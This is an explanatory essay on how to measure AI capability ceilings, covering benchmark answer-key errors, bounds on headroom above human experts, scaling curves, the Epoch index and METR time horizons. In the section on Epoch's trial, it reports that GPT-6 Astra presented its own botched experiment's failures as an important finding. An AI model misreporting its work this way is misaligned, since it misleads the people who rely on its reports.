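The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Some of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profits, with computing costs falling more slowly than the price.

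Genewein and colleagues estimate more cautiously that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

They also estimate that if spending on computers keeps growing as it has, effective computing power will rise tenfold a year. After a decade, there would be enough to run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, which would reduce the number of copies.

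Lower prices change which jobs are worth doing. Suppose an expert charges £50 to check a contract, and one contract in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost £1,000. A check saves £10 on average, so it isn't worth £50. If an AI finds the same mistakes for £1 per contract, checking every contract becomes worthwhile, even though the AI is no better than the expert at reading them. A company with 10,000 contracts would spend £10,000 to avoid £100,000 of losses.

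### When better work is worth nothing extra

In many jobs, something other than the worker's skill determines the result. Second Thoughts points out that a person on an assembly line can't work faster than the line moves, and that a support agent can't finish a conversation faster than the customer talks. A crane operator needs considerable skill, but the crane limits how much even the best operator can lift.

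In other jobs, the work must meet a standard, and there is no reward for exceeding it. If a bridge has to carry 40 tonnes, a cleverer engineer might make it cheaper, but designing it to carry 400 won't make it more useful. Once a translated instruction manual is clear and correct, most readers gain nothing from a more elegant version.

We can often put a price on the last gains in quality. Suppose an office processes 10,000 forms a year, and an AI raises the office's accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, preventing 90 mistakes. If each mistake costs £20 to put right, the improvement is worth £1,800 a year, perhaps less than the cost of installing the system. If each mistake costs £20,000, it is worth £1.8 million a year. Two people could therefore agree about the AI's accuracy but disagree about its importance because they have different forms in mind.

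Contests are different because success depends on doing better than the opponent. A lawyer whose argument is slightly better than the other side's may win the whole case, so a small advantage remains valuable until the other side matches it.

### Proofs about software

Machine-checked proofs meet a standard that nobody can exceed. Once a proof establishes that a program has a certain property, a more intelligent system can't establish it any more firmly. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that a language model can safely write such proofs even if it often produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid attempt.

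Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone attempted them for ordinary software.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs finish normally, without crashes or memory errors, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Engineers had written the programs for fuzzing, in which a computer feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes.

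Fuzzing alone could never show that a program is safe on every input. An input of nearly 64 megabytes contains about 500 million bits, so there are around 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. If a program passes a million random tests, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. That might be good enough for everyday use, but an attacker will search for the inputs that fail. Making a program always safe instead of nearly always safe therefore improves its reliability only slightly but its security a lot. Once that property has been proved, further effort to prove it is wasted.

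People still have to choose which property to prove, because a program that never crashes may give the wrong answer every time. These proofs also apply only to a model of one type of processor running Linux, so they don't rule out faults in a real chip. A better AI could prove more demanding properties, or cover thousands more libraries at a lower price.

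## How to estimate a ceiling that no human has reached

A proof checker can confirm a result that no expert could judge, but most tests of AI depend on experts to decide which answers are right. Manheim argues that such tests can show that a system has matched experts, but not that it has far surpassed them. In 1970, for example, researchers could have tested chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. He thinks this would have worked until about the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred no longer always won.

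When experts supply a test's answers, a system that outperforms them may score lower than one that copies them. Suppose radiologists check 1,000 scans for cancer, finding 20 cases and missing another 10 that no human can see. An AI that finds all 30 scores 99%, while one that repeats the radiologists' answers scores 100%.

Some of the 10 patients would develop visible cancers within a year or so, and the AI's score would rise if anybody went back to check. Treatment recommendations are harder to judge. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A clinical trial could show whether it works, but only if someone took the suggestion seriously enough to run one.

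### False ceilings from faulty answer keys

Even when questions have objectively correct answers, the people who write the answer key make mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. If every error had made the right answer count as wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. The MIT competition took place before this correction, so some of the problems that no team solved may have had faulty keys.

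Researchers can look for errors in an answer key by finding questions on which many AI models agree with each other but not with the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave twelve models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and they found that the key was wrong in all 63.

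This method misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 of the keys, and the twelve models had unanimously opposed only 34 of those, or 40%. Yue and Vance found 29 new errors among the questions that the experts hadn't reviewed. If the models also caught 40% of the errors there, those questions contain about 73 wrong keys, which brings the total to roughly 158, or 2.9% of the exam. A perfect student would then score about 97%, and a model at 95% could gain only 2 more points.

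Models share mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on a test about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. Some of that agreement may come from questions where the key was wrong and both models were right, so people still have to check the disputed questions.

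Wrong answer keys affect the apparent ceiling more than they affect the ranking of models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend the published answer whenever Opus objected. Removing the 125 questions that both rejected raised the accuracy of all twelve models by 2 to 3 points and left their order almost unchanged. But 552 of the 612 were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that every model missed, so removing some of them was likely to raise the scores.

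A faulty test can also accept wrong answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, are broken. NeuronFeed reports that the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the other tasks make up only about 70% of the test. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incorrect program could pass.

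### Upper bounds, lower bounds and guesses

Researchers can estimate the headroom above human experts without a perfect performer for comparison. Some methods give a lower bound on it, and others give an upper bound.

| Method | What it gives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the same thing twice | Upper bound on headroom | The errors in the two measurements are unrelated and unpredictable |
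| Pooling experts' answers | Lower bound, compared with single experts | The pool has no information that the single experts lacked |
| Finding patterns in experts' errors | Lower bound | The patterns continue in new cases |
| Contests and handicaps | Lower bound, if a machine wins | The contest measures the relevant skill |
| Proof that a solution works | Lower bound | The formal statement means what people intended |
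| Proof that nothing better exists | Upper bound | The same |
| Extending a scaling curve | A guess | The curve keeps its shape beyond the data |

A wide gap between the lower and upper bounds means that nobody yet knows how much room is left.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Suppose two examiners independently mark the same essays, and their marks correlate at 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each mark consists of the essay's quality plus the examiner's error. Let V be the variance of quality (a measure of how much it differs between essays) and let e be the variance of each examiner's errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality and to each other, the correlation between the two sets of marks is

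V / (V + e) = 0.8.

The best possible predictor of one examiner's marks would know each essay's true quality, but not the examiner's error. Its predictions would correlate with the marks at

√(V / (V + e)) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

The second examiner's marks correlate with the first's at 0.8, so an AI that predicts the first examiner's marks can be expected to reach a correlation of at most 0.89, which is 0.09 higher than the second examiner's. An AI that reaches 0.85 has closed more than half of that gap.

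The limit depends as much on the measurement as on the task. With four such examiners, the correlation between their average mark and true quality would be about 0.97, so a better judge of essays could score higher against that average.

The calculation fails if the errors are predictable. An AI that learned that the first examiner gives low marks on Friday afternoons could exceed 0.89 without being a better judge of essays. If both examiners are too generous to long essays, the formula counts that shared bias as quality. An AI could then reach 0.89 by copying the bias, while one that judged essays correctly would score lower.

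### Pooling experts

If the average of several experts' estimates is more accurate than a typical expert's, the experts were individually below the ceiling. We can also estimate how much a larger group would gain. When experts' individual errors are unrelated, the average squared error of a group of n is

c + v/n,

where v is the part that averaging removes and c is the part that remains however large the group is. Suppose single experts have an average squared error of 0.20 and pairs have 0.18. Then v is 0.04 and c is 0.16, so a perfect reasoner could improve on single experts by at least 0.04. It might improve on them by more, because c includes any mistakes that all the experts share as well as the irreducible error. For the same reason, a lack of improvement from averaging doesn't show that experts are near the ceiling.

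Another way to pool experts is to count every question that at least one of them got right, as Epoch AI did at the MIT competition. This works for problems whose answers are hard to guess. It would be useless on yes-or-no questions, since at least one of eight people guessing at random would be right 99.6% of the time.

Epoch AI also tried to estimate how the MIT teams would have done on all of FrontierMath, which had a different mix of easy and hard problems. Adjusting for difficulty raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score of all eight teams from 35% to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full test, and it scored 19%. The human figures may therefore be much too high as well.

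### Finding patterns in the errors

If someone can predict experts' errors from the available information, the experts did not make full use of that information.

Suppose doctors estimate how long patients will stay in hospital, with an average squared error of 25 (a typical error of 5 days). Half the patients are over 80. On average, the doctors underestimate these patients' stays by 2 days and overestimate the other patients' stays by 2 days. Adding 2 days to the estimates for the older patients and subtracting 2 from the rest lowers the average squared error by 2² = 4, to 21. The doctors knew everyone's age, so at least 16% of their squared error was avoidable. This conclusion requires the pattern to hold for new patients too, since it could have arisen by chance.

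*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) looked for predictable errors in a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 71% of a set of MMLU questions correctly. One way to predict its mistakes is to ask it the same question 100 times and see how often it gives the same answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, this method ranked the right one as more reliable 65% of the time. Checking whether two larger models agreed with the answer ranked the right one higher 77% of the time, using about 1/22 of the compute.

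Checking the smaller model's consistency therefore missed some of its mistakes. But the larger models may have contained more information, so this doesn't prove that the smaller one had enough to do better. The advantage also varied between models and disappeared for one of the five tested. Recognising a probable mistake is useful when a person can take over the question, though it doesn't supply the right answer.

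### Extending a scaling curve

AI models usually improve in a regular way as they grow, so researchers can also estimate a ceiling by extrapolation. They plot the error against model size or the amount of training data, fit a curve and calculate where it would level off.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the next piece of text, and fitted the formula

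loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69. At that loss, a model would typically give the actual next piece of text a probability of e^(−1.69), or about 18%.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the DeepMind paper's graphs. They found that the published formula fitted the data poorly, and their own fit put E at 1.82. They also found the original margins of error far too narrow, because such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500.

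For the Chinchilla model itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the correction cuts the estimated headroom by more than a third. The original formula implies an avoidable loss of about 0.25, and the new fit implies about 0.16.

Small inaccuracies in the data can greatly change a ceiling estimated by extending a curve. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 40% to 30% to 25% with successive tenfold increases in computing power. The second improvement is half as large as the first, and if that pattern continues, the error rate should level off at 20%. If the third measurement had been 24%, the same method would have given 15%, and if it had been 26%, about 23%.

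Even an accurate curve describes only one kind of model learning from one kind of data. A new method's curve may level off lower, and E also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. Alexander's estimates of the ceiling on forecasting are guesses for a similar reason.

### Contests and adjustable difficulty

A contest needs no expert judge, because the rules determine the winner. According to Manheim, we know from games between programs that chess programs didn't become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue. Handicaps, such as having Leela play without a rook, extend the comparison.

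Making a task harder can do the same where there is no opponent. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games of the strategy video game Slay the Spire on the basic setting, so no one could beat it by more than 2 percentage points. On the hardest setting it wins 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Someone who tested only the basic setting could have concluded that the model was near the ceiling and that no human could beat it by much.

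The proofs about checkers and the matrix multiplication exponent ruled out further improvement, but winning a contest does not. Most professional work has neither a contest to win nor a proof of a limit, so researchers still compare AI with people directly.

### Placing people on an index of AI ability

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale as if they were models.

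| Group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, the best model included | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The human figures are based on very few results, mostly two to four per group. The level for top performers comes from one geography game player and one mathematician, the Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90% on MATH. Expert baselines also vary. Two groups of experts scored 81% and 70% on GPQA Diamond, so a model that scores 86% is 5 points ahead of the first group and 16 ahead of the second.

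A single scale also fits people and AI differently. Someone who can solve PhD-level chemistry problems can almost certainly answer common-sense questions, but an AI model that can solve the same problems may get those questions wrong. The lab therefore left out 8 of the 38 tests. When it put them back, average humans ranked above domain experts, because most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense tests that are hard for AI.

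Even among AI models, the ranking depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but 164 on software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The lab extended the trend for AI models and predicted that they would reach its top-performer level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval doesn't fix the weakness of having only two people at the top of the scale. The scale also doesn't show where the ceiling is, because the best human score is only a point on it.

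### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI also tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, with about the same background information as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

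Work that meets 65% of the requirements can still be unusable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a large difference that doesn't show up in Epoch's index, where the two roughly tie.

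The trial can't measure performance far above the human level, because a score of 100% means only that the work is good enough for Epoch. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test useful for finding what AI still can't do, but it also lowers a model's average score.

### Why METR finds measurement harder

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

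The tasks behind METR's early estimates became too easy. Most of them took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model can do nearly all of them, the result depends on a few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate.

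Adding longer tasks helps, but paying people to spend days on each one is expensive. Cotra notes that for the long tasks, METR more often had to estimate how long people would need instead of timing them. This scale also can't extend to tasks that no human can complete, because they have no human completion time.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

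METR has also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The staff are probably right about today's designs, but if a future model proposed a test whose value they couldn't recognise, they would rate it just as low.
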